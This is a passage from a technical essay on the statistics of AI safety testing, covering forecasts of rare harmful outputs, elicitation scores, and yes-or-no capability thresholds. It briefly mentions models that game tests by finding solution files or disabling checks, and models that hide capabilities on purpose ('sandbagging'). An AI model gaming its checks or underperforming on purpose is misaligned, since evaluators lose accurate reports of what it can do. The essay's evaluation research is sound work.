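Removing one request in 1,000 cuts the forecast for 100,000 requests by three quarters. If a policy required action at a forecast of 25%, the decision breakdown point would be 0.1% of the test, the smallest value possible. Errors can raise the forecast just as sharply. If a faulty judge raised the highest probability from 5% to 50%, the forecast would exceed 99%.

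In the last row, the model has become more dangerous on nine requests and safer on none, yet the forecast falls by almost half. Raising the lower points brings them closer to the top one, so the line predicts that probabilities will grow more slowly as more requests arrive. The forecast is therefore not monotone, and a developer could lower it by making the model slightly worse on certain requests.

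Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast from only ten values is sensitive to the particular test set. When they averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the error for the share of requests above a given probability fell from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude. About half of the error therefore came from which requests happened to be in the test set, and a developer with only one test set can't remove that part by averaging. Jones and colleagues do not report how a forecast changes when its highest point is removed, and they left uncertainty estimates to future work.

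Fitting more points makes the line steadier. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated that, for a straight tail, the expected squared error relative to the spread of the scores involved falls from 0.74 with 10 points to 0.16 with 50. But if the tail is curved, more points cover a longer stretch of it, which a line fits less well. On one measure computed from real conversations, the average error grew about sixfold when they fitted 500 points instead of 10.

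Another option is to give extreme points less weight. *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (Ruckdeschel and Horbenko, 2010) does this for a related tail model, with banks' operational losses in mind. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit this model, is the most accurate method if the model is exactly right, but loses that advantage when the data deviate even slightly. The paper's alternatives limit the influence of any single observation. For safety tests, they have the same drawback as trimmed tail averages, because they can discount the highest point, which may be the only example of a new kind of attack.

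### Kinds of request that the test lacks

Even a perfectly steady fit describes only the kinds of request in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts. The first is random noise, which makes forecasts based on ten data points too high on average. The second comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. The third appears when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of request that the test missed, and it always makes the forecast too low.

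In one of their experiments, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, no method of fitting its 44 scores could have revealed how the model would respond to these attacks.

They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For each of the eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These tests used only 44 prompts, less than half the number in the original paper's smallest test. With 5,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high on four of five measures, so adding a fixed safety margin wouldn't reliably correct the error.

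The worst case in deployment is unstable, however well it is estimated. If two requests in every million are of a kind that always makes the model fail, the distribution of failure probabilities moves by at most 0.000002 in total variation or Wasserstein distance, but the worst case among a million requests can go from almost zero to 100%. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a general version of this for scores without an upper limit. However small the Wasserstein distance between the test and deployment distributions, the gap between their extreme values can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is big enough. Requiring test requests to closely resemble real ones on average therefore does not make a forecast of the worst case reliable.

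Their own remedy is to train the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. But a predictable model is not necessarily safe. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, training without safeguards against added risk cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method blocks changes that would raise a risk score, and it lowered both the risk and the error.

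### Measuring very small probabilities

Most experiments by Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence, because measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer takes so many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first asked five open models 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak (a trick to get around the model's safety training). Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 random samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

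Importance sampling can estimate a model's failure rate without taking 10,000 samples. The answers come from an unsafe version of the model, made by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal. A judge marks each answer as harmful or not, and each harmful answer receives a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers estimates the original model's failure rate.

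Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01%. At that rate, testers who drew 500 ordinary samples from the original model would see no failures 95% of the time. In the experiments, importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and produced matching estimates.

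The weights can also make the estimate sensitive to grading errors. In an ordinary sample of 1,000 answers, one misgraded answer moves the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. Here it moves the estimate by its weight divided by 1,000, and the weight is large if the original model is much more likely to give that answer than the unsafe version is. Angell and colleagues keep the two versions similar by blending their word probabilities and by letting the original model finish answers that the unsafe version began, which also limits the weights. If the blend is half and half and the original model takes over after ten tokens (words or parts of words), no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In the worst case, one misgraded answer in 1,000 could still move the estimate from 0 to 100%. Most weights will be far smaller, and testers could easily report the largest one to show how much a single grading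 error could matter.

The choice of wording matters at least as much. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make the questions more effective as attacks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. A test that used only the original wording would rank this question among the safest.

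They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of questions with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They took F directly from the test questions without fitting a tail. The predictions were accurate, but the task was much easier than forecasting a real deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and if the split was random across rewordings, nearly every question had versions in both sets.

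Without a fitted tail, the forecast can't go beyond the highest value in the test, because F(τ) equals 1 for any τ above it. The formula is also as steep near zero as a best-of-K score. Their test set had about 2,300 questions and their deployment set about 5,400. With those sizes, a single test question above τ raises the predicted chance that at least one deployment question will exceed it from zero to about 90%. Like Jones and colleagues, they do not report how much one question changes the forecast.

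### When no attempt fails

Often the data consist only of pass-or-fail marks, and every attempt passed. The observed failure rate is then zero, but the true rate need not be. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 3/n.

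Kaur gives the exact limits for two benchmark sizes, 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false signals. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the rate of false signals, below the 20% that the study had set in advance as tolerable. The evaluator therefore passed, but the result does not come close to showing that it never gives false signals.

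The upper limit is also much more stable than the any-success verdict. One failure raises it from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. With 20,000 attempts, a single misgraded answer moves the limit only from 0.015% to 0.024%.

The rule assumes independent attempts. Twenty thousand attempts made up of 100 tries at each of 200 requests are not independent, because tries at the same request tend to have the same outcome. If the model always fails on some requests and never on others, the test amounts to 200 observations, and the limit is 1.5% instead of 0.015%. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related items in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, this nearly halves the effective sample size. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends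 calculating the limit itself with a statistical model of the grouping.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. A test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless there is reason to think deployment requests are like the test requests.

### How much a clean result can show

An upper limit of 3/n may still be far above the rates that matter. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours a low failure rate over a higher one. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

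[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]ⁿ.

A clean result, meaning no failures, on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher failure rate as under the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of about 43%. A model with the higher rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time, so the result is not surprising under either rate.

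Kaur calls the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds, within a given testing budget, the evidential ceiling. For a clean result it leads to a minimum rate that a benchmark can deal with. Suppose the safer rate is half the dangerous one, and a clean result has to multiply the odds of danger by τ or less. The dangerous rate must then be at least about

−ln τ / (0.5 × N),

where N is the largest number of independent trials that testers can afford. With 100,000 trials and τ = 0.5, which only asks the result to halve the odds, the minimum is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below that rate no clean result meets the standard, whatever the prompts are. A stricter standard raises the minimum. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay and the odds start out even, τ should be 0.01, and the minimum rises to about 0.009%.

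For common failures, the same formula gives manageable sample sizes. If a dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the model is dangerous, and 458 cut them to a tenth.

The minimum applies to ordinary prompts that rarely cause a failure even in an unsafe model. A skilled attack campaign can be far more informative. Suppose it would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same drop would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall only by a third. Testers therefore have to know the campaign's success rate on both kinds of model. Kaur suggests measuring one of the two rates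 on a reference model known to have the capability. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can help estimate rarer failures because a request with a failure probability of 1% carries more information than one marked "passed". But they extrapolate beyond the data by assuming that the tail keeps its shape, and a test that finds no failures cannot confirm that assumption.

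### One confirmed failure

Robust statistical methods limit the influence of a single extreme value because it may be a typing error or a faulty measurement. Many safety researchers would object that a harmful answer is not such an error, because a model that has given working instructions for a weapon even once can do so, however often it refuses. On this view, a score that discards the failure as an outlier leaves out the most important result of the test.

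The objection is right about claims that a model can never do something. One real counterexample refutes such a claim, but tests that find no failures barely support it, because a model with a very rare failure would produce the same results. Kaur quantifies the difference. Suppose the procedure has probability ε of reporting a reproduced failure for a model that is incapable of it. Such a report then multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the failure by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε = 1%. A test that finds no failures multiplies those odds by a factor close to 1, whatever the size of the test.

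The strength of the proof depends entirely on ε, which grows with the size of the search. The judge produces about 20 false alarms on a safe model's 20,000 answers, so getting at least one alarm is no evidence that a model is capable. Suppose an expert then rereads the flagged answers and wrongly confirms each false alarm with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one survives is still 18%, so the factor is about 5.5, not 100. If the model had a 1% chance of being capable before the test, that chance is now about 5%. A second expert with the same error rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would reduce ε to 0.2% and raise the factor to about 500. A second expert who misunderstands the chemistry in the same way as the first would add nothing. Running the suspect request again helps to show that the answer wasn't a sampling accident, but it does not show that the instructions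 work.

A single failure is weak evidence about how often a model fails, even if nobody doubts the failure itself. One failure in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of only 1.5. It favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would normally have produced about five failures. Kaur warns against comparing the factor 1/ε with the likelihood ratio of a clean result to argue that a failure is many times more informative, because 1/ε concerns whether the model can fail and the likelihood ratio concerns how often it does.

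Even when a model is known to be capable of a failure, it still matters how often the failure occurs. One confirmed failure in 20,000 independent attempts gives an estimated rate of 0.005%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.00013% to 0.028%. The ends of this interval differ by a factor of 220, which is too wide to tell whether the rate is above or below a trigger set at, say, 0.01%. But even at the lower end, a billion similar requests would be expected to produce more than 1,000 failures.

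## Capability scores taken from the strongest elicitation

To find out what a determined user could get a model to do, testers look for its best performance rather than its failure rate. They try several prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it work for longer or train it further, and then report the highest score.

They do this because a weak test understates what such a user could achieve. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 result from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which elicitation affected performance on certain agent tasks much more than the choice of model version did.

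### A maximum of averages

Suppose testers try m methods on the same n items. If X̄ⱼ is the average result with method j, the score is

S = max(X̄₁, X̄₂, …, X̄ₘ).

Unlike best-of-K attack success, this score averages each method's results first, then takes the maximum across methods. One misgraded answer still moves it by at most 1/n, but an error that affects a whole run can move it by much more. If nine methods score 20% and a tenth scores 60%, S is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the other nine had scored zero. Adding an eleventh method can raise S but never lower it.

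*Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that models sometimes score highly without solving the task. For example, they may find solution files left in the test environment or disable the checks on their work. If this happens under one method, S can rise to nearly 100% regardless of the results from the other methods.

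The decision breakdown point is just as lopsided. If ten methods have 200 pass-or-fail marks each, the best score is 40% and the cutoff is 50%, then 20 false successes under the best method, 1% of all marks, are enough to reach the cutoff. An average of 40% over all ten methods would need 200 false successes. To bring S back below a cutoff, someone has to lower every method that reached it. For a fixed number of methods m, the score is continuous, because altering a share ε of all marks moves it by at most m × ε. But this limit rises with every method that testers add.

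### Why the highest score is too high

The highest score tends to be too high even if every run works properly. Each average contains some luck, and the method that comes out on top has usually had more than its share. Economists call this the winner's curse. If the methods are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ, the formula in Arbuzov (2026), *Decision System Engineering*, gives an average overstatement of

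σ × cₘ,

where cₘ is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten methods c is 1.54, so a standard error of 3 points produces an overstatement of about 4.6 points.

| Equally good methods tried | Average overstatement, in standard errors | With a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
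| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |

A test of about 280 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. Four times as many items would halve both the standard error and the overstatement that comes from using the strongest elicitation's score.

The best of ten scores is consistently too high, and repeating the whole exercise would not reveal this. The best score varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, compared with 3 for a single method, so it looks more reliable than any of the results behind it.

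In practice the overstatement is often smaller. Methods tested on the same items tend to have correlated errors, because easy items raise all their scores. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the overstatement from 4.6 points to 3.3. Methods also differ in quality, which changes Arbuzov's formula to σ × √(1 − λ) × cₘ, where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If the methods' true levels have a standard deviation of 6 points, λ is 0.8 and the top method's score is about 2.1 points too high.

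Testers often tune a prompt step by step and keep each change that raises the measured score, including some that make performance worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a change that lowers performance by exactly one standard error. If the standard error is 3 points, this 3-point loss appears as a gain 16% of the time, and the apparent gain then averages about 1.6 points.

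Measured effects are of a similar size. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran two automatic prompt searches for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the result averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. Part of this gap arises because the reference assumes a rule that spreads its choice over several prompts. Choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half shrank the gap by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and this reduction is a better guide to the selection bias. For one search method on mathematics, the highest score agreed with the reference on whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases.

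The same bias arises when people pick the best of several models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. As a check, they chose the top model on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The first score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their statistical correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

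### The method nobody tried

Selection bias is bounded and shrinks as the test gets more items, but the error from leaving out a strong elicitation method has no such bound. If the best method tested scores 20% and an untried one would have scored 90%, the result is 70 points too low, and adding items will neither reduce nor reveal the error.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain, shows how much the effect of extra elicitation effort depends on the subject. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat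 the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing.

In cybersecurity, neither of these helped much, because the original model never refused and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the gain from training was within the margin of error. No other method they tried added more than four percentage points.

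OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not have found the maximum. They used small training sets and simple tools, and an attacker could restore biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with rival open models they had not retrained, so the comparison understates what the rivals could do.

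Elicitation effort also includes how long a model is allowed to work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, running each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without it. They raised the token limit far above the usual level for some benchmarks and only modestly for others.

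| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

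The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. A small gain from one kind of effort does not rule out a large gain from another. On HealthBench, giving models more tokens added almost nothing, but letting them submit several answers and counting the best one added 14.2 points on a pass-or-fail version of the test.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable by a model only if the model solved it in at least two runs. This protects against a single faulty run. If each of five runs has a 1% chance of a false success, requiring one success wrongly credits an unsolved task 4.9% of the time, while requiring two does so 0.1% of the time. But requiring two successes also makes the measure less sensitive to rare abilities. Over five runs, a model that solves a task one time in ten on average gets credit 41% of the time if one success is required and only 8% of the time if two are.

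The token limit has an even larger effect on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which most attackers could easily afford.

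### Lower bound or estimate

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", but tests measure only how well it performed. Readers can take a best score of 40% as a lower bound (the model can solve at least 40% of such tasks) or as an estimate (it can solve about 40%).

Suppose a new method then raises the score from 40% to 60%. "At least 40%" remains true, but "about 40%" was 20 points too low. A lower bound can jump upwards without having been wrong, because leaving out a method makes it less informative but not false. It is false only if luck or a fault inflated the highest score, which testers can check by running that method again. An estimate can be too high because of selection bias or too low because of untried methods, so instability is a bigger problem for an estimate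 than for a lower bound.

Reading the score as a lower bound is safer but supports fewer decisions. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a dangerous level, but not that it has stayed below one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A developer that clears a model because its best score fell short of a threshold is treating the score as an estimate, even if it reports the score as a lower bound. The model may also have hidden a capability on purpose, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) call "sandbagging" in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

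Plotting the score against the budget gives some indication of how far the score may understate the model's capability. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound. A flat curve suggests that the score is closer to the model's full capability, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits or poor tools can also flatten the curve.

Two lower bounds cannot rank two models, because a model that solves at least 40% of tasks may still be more capable than one that solves at least 50%. Scores treated as estimates can be compared, but only if the testers put equal effort into each model. With the standard error of 3 points used above, a model tested with 20 equally good methods would outscore an equally capable model tested with two by 3.9 points on average.

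### What testers must fix in advance

Evaluators should first set a budget for tokens, number of tries, further training, and staff time. The budget should match the resources of the attacker the test is about, since a state agency has far more than a lone amateur. It should then be reported with the score. For example, AISI reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test. It adds that results under this token limit understate what frontier models can do.

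Keeping the methods the same is harder, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The International Network recommends that graders always apply the same criteria, but accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers can then keep the search procedure the same instead of the prompt. They decide beforehand which methods to start from, how many changes to try and when to stop, and they log every setting, including those they discard. Without that log, readers cannot tell how many settings the best one was chosen from. Zhang and colleagues similarly define the quantity to report as the expected performance, on new data, of whatever a given search returns with a given budget.

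Finally, testers should run the winning method again and count only the result of that run. Rerunning it on the same items removes the luck of random sampling, but testers need new items to find out whether the prompt works beyond the ones used to choose it. The International Network suggests exploring on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Holding items back removes the bias but makes the score on a short test noisier. If testers keep back 50 of 200 items, the standard error at a success rate of 50% doubles from 3.5 to 7.1 points, so they may have to write more items.

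The run on fresh items also has to be the last. If the result disappoints testers and they go back to look for a better method, those items become part of the search and are no longer fresh. METR (2024) allows testers to repair "spurious" failures even during the final test but tells them to leave "real" ones alone. Testers should agree on how to tell the two apart before they start, because every failure they later call spurious can raise the score.

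## Yes-or-no capability flags

Many policies reduce a model's score to a capability flag, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Such a flag cannot vary continuously with the model's true ability. Suppose ability can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the flag is 0 ("no") at the bottom of the scale and 1 ("yes") at the top. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that takes both values must also take every value in between, such as 0.5. The flag is only ever 0 or 1, so somewhere on the scale two models of almost equal ability get opposite verdicts.

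A yes-or-no flag must switch between no and yes at some threshold, and its designer can choose only where. The practical concern is how often real models score near that threshold and how often the flag misclassifies them.

### Five items out of 200

Suppose a test has 200 hacking tasks, and a model is flagged if it passes at least 40 of them (20%). A model that passes 35 (17.5%) is not flagged. Five more passes would change that result, so the upward decision breakdown point is 2.5% of the items.

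The chance that a rerun reverses the verdict depends on whether the tasks change. If testers drew 200 new tasks of the same kind and the model's true pass rate were exactly 17.5%, the model would reach 40 passes about 20% of the time. But 17.5% is an estimate with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and allowing for this raises the chance to about 28%. A rerun on the same tasks usually varies less. If the model always passes 25 of them, never passes 155, and passes each of the other 20 half the time, it still averages 35 passes but reaches 40 in only 2% of reruns.

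Regrading the same answers can shift a result by much of the example's 2.5-point margin. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) measured this effect for an automatic judge that accepts or rejects AI-written school test questions. The judge's underlying scores hardly moved between gradings, with an average standard deviation of at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet its verdict flipped for 6.2% of multiple-choice questions and 6.6% of fill-in-the-gap questions, probably because many scores were close to the pass mark. A batch's pass rate moved by 1.8 points on average, and by 8 points in one batch of 50. The batches were not a random sample, since about half were regraded after technical errors.

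Changes to single items often cancel out. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) analyzes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change per item was 0.068, but the median change in the total score was 0.007. On 200 pass-or-fail items, about 14 results would change, for a net shift of one or two. The combinations share items and related models, so they amount to a single data set. Still, the results suggest that a flag can stay the same after many more than five changes if the changes don't all go in the same direction.

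### More items only narrow the uncertain band

For a large test, the chance that the flag goes up is approximately

Φ(√n × (p − c)/σ),

where p is the model's true pass rate, c the threshold, n the number of items and Φ the standard normal distribution function. Near a threshold of 20%, σ, the standard deviation of a single result, is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, derive this formula for factories, which often approve a production process if a quality index estimated from 20 to 50 parts reaches 1.33. When p equals c, the formula gives Φ(0), or one half, whatever the value of n. In the example, a model with a true pass rate of exactly 20% gets the flag in 53% of tests with 200 items and in 50.3% of tests with 20,000. (The chance is slightly above half because a score of exactly 20% counts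 as crossing.)

Extra items do help with models a little further from the threshold. The table shows how close a model must be for the less likely verdict to have at least a 10% chance.

| Items | Distance from the 20% threshold |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.2 points |
| 200 | 3.6 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points |
| 3,200 | 0.9 points |
| 20,000 | 0.4 points |

The width of this band is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

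If models' true pass rates were spread evenly over the whole scale, about 7% of models would fall inside the band of a 200-item test. A developer's series of improving models is more likely to include one in the band, because the series has to pass the threshold at some point. If each release adds 15 points, the chance that one lands in the band is 7.2/15, or about one half. Incentives can make near-threshold results more common. Jiang and Yang note that manufacturers may deliberately run a process close to the limit to balance cost against quality, and they found many near-threshold cases among 880 measured dimensions of manufactured parts. A developer that stops strengthening a model just below a threshold would produce the same pattern. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but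 that it was very unsure whether they had passed them.

Gekker and colleagues recommend testing at the critical difficulty level and at levels within some margin of it. The extra tests show when a model is getting close to the critical level, before its flag has to change to yes, but they don't make the verdict more certain.

### Three rules for one result

International guidance from JCGM (2012), a joint committee of measurement organisations, gives a formula for the probability that an item respects an upper limit:

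Φ((limit − estimate)/standard uncertainty).

For the model with 35 passes, (20 − 17.5)/2.7 is about 0.93, which gives a probability of 82% that the true pass rate is below 20%. The calculation assumes that testers knew little about the model beforehand. A 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 12.2% to 22.8%. When an interval crosses the limit like this, JCGM treats conformity as undecided unless more is known about the uncertainty. A policy still has to say what happens then, and there are three common choices:

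- The estimate rule raises the flag if the score reaches the threshold, so at 40 passes.
- A rule-in rule raises it only if the test shows with 95% confidence that the model has crossed. A model at exactly 20% gets 50 or more passes just under 5% of the time, so the flag goes up at 50.
- A rule-out rule raises it unless the test shows with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold. A model at exactly 20% gets 30 or fewer passes about 4% of the time, so the flag goes up at 31.

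The model with 35 passes gets a flag only under the rule-out rule. The next table gives the chance of a flag for models with different true pass rates.

| True pass rate | Estimate rule | Rule-in | Rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 1% |
| 15% | 3% | below 0.1% | 45% |
| 20% | 53% | 5% | 96% |
| 25% | 96% | 53% | above 99.9% |
| 30% | above 99.9% | 95% | above 99.9% |

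The rule-in rule misses a model at 25% almost half the time, while the rule-out rule raises a false alarm about a model at 15% almost as often. The ISO/IEC (2012) version of the JCGM guide calls the risk of accepting a bad item the "consumer's risk" and the risk of rejecting a good one the "producer's risk."

The rules also differ in who has to supply the evidence. Under a rule-in rule, whoever wants the model restricted must supply it, so a developer benefits from a small test. With 20 items, the model would be flagged only if it passed at least 8, or 40%. Under a rule-out rule, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. A test with 13 items or fewer cannot show this even if the model fails them all, because a model at 20% would fail all 13 more than 5% of the time. With 800 items, the rule-in cutoff falls to about 22% and the rule-out cutoff rises to about 18%, so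 a developer under a rule-out rule has a reason to pay for more testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had something close to a rule-out rule in May 2025, when it allowed ordinary safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds.

The jump remains under either confidence requirement. The rule-in rule moves it up to 25%, and the rule-out rule moves it down to just over 15%. The result with 35 passes would need 15 more passes to get a rule-in flag, or five fewer to avoid the rule-out flag.

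*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) argues that approval rules should weigh the uncertainty of an estimate against the risk the decision-maker will accept. In the example, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is about 18%. Raising the flag is therefore the better choice on average if a missed danger is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm (the ratio of 82% to 18%, calculated before rounding).

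The 95% confidence level accounts for only sampling error. If weak elicitation lowers a model's pass rate from its true value of 20% to 16%, the rule-out rule clears the model in 39% of tests instead of 4%.

### Tasks that count only if every step succeeds

The marks on single items can also jump. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p once the earlier ones have, the model completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 90% to 95% raises the completion rate from 35% to 60%. If every task in the 200-item example had ten such steps, the model with a 17.5% pass rate would succeed at each step 84.0% of the time, and it would reach the threshold at 85.1%.

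The completion rate for a ten-step task is continuous in the per-step reliability p, but its slope, 10p⁹, is 6.3 at p = 95%, so a small change in p changes the completion rate by about six times as much. Grading errors also accumulate across steps, so a judge that wrongly fails 1% of successful steps rejects about 10% of fully completed tasks.

Counting only complete successes is often realistic, because many attacks fail if any step fails. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) models the success of a cyberattack as the product of the success rates of its phases, using results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. A model that had to complete all 32 steps in a row would succeed 19% of the time if it were 95% reliable at each step, and 52% of the time if it were 98% reliable. A score that gave partial credit would rise more smoothly, but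 a model that always completed nine steps out of ten would score 90% even if it never finished an attack. Whether that score is too high depends on whether the attacker could do the remaining step without help.

This steepness was central to a debate about "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that researchers' choice of metric produced most of the suddenness. The chance of getting L tokens right in a row is roughly the chance of getting each token right, raised to the power L. If the per-token chance rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting all L right stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics,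 one that gave credit only for an exact match with the right answer and one that gave credit only if the model put the highest probability on the correct option.

They also rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on arithmetic. Under exact matching, the ability to add or multiply seemed to appear suddenly, but when they counted wrong digits instead, performance improved smoothly. Small tests had added to the effect, because even the smaller models scored above chance when there were more questions. On a 200-item test, a model that solves one task in 1,000 scores zero 82% of the time, and that zero can look like a complete lack of ability.

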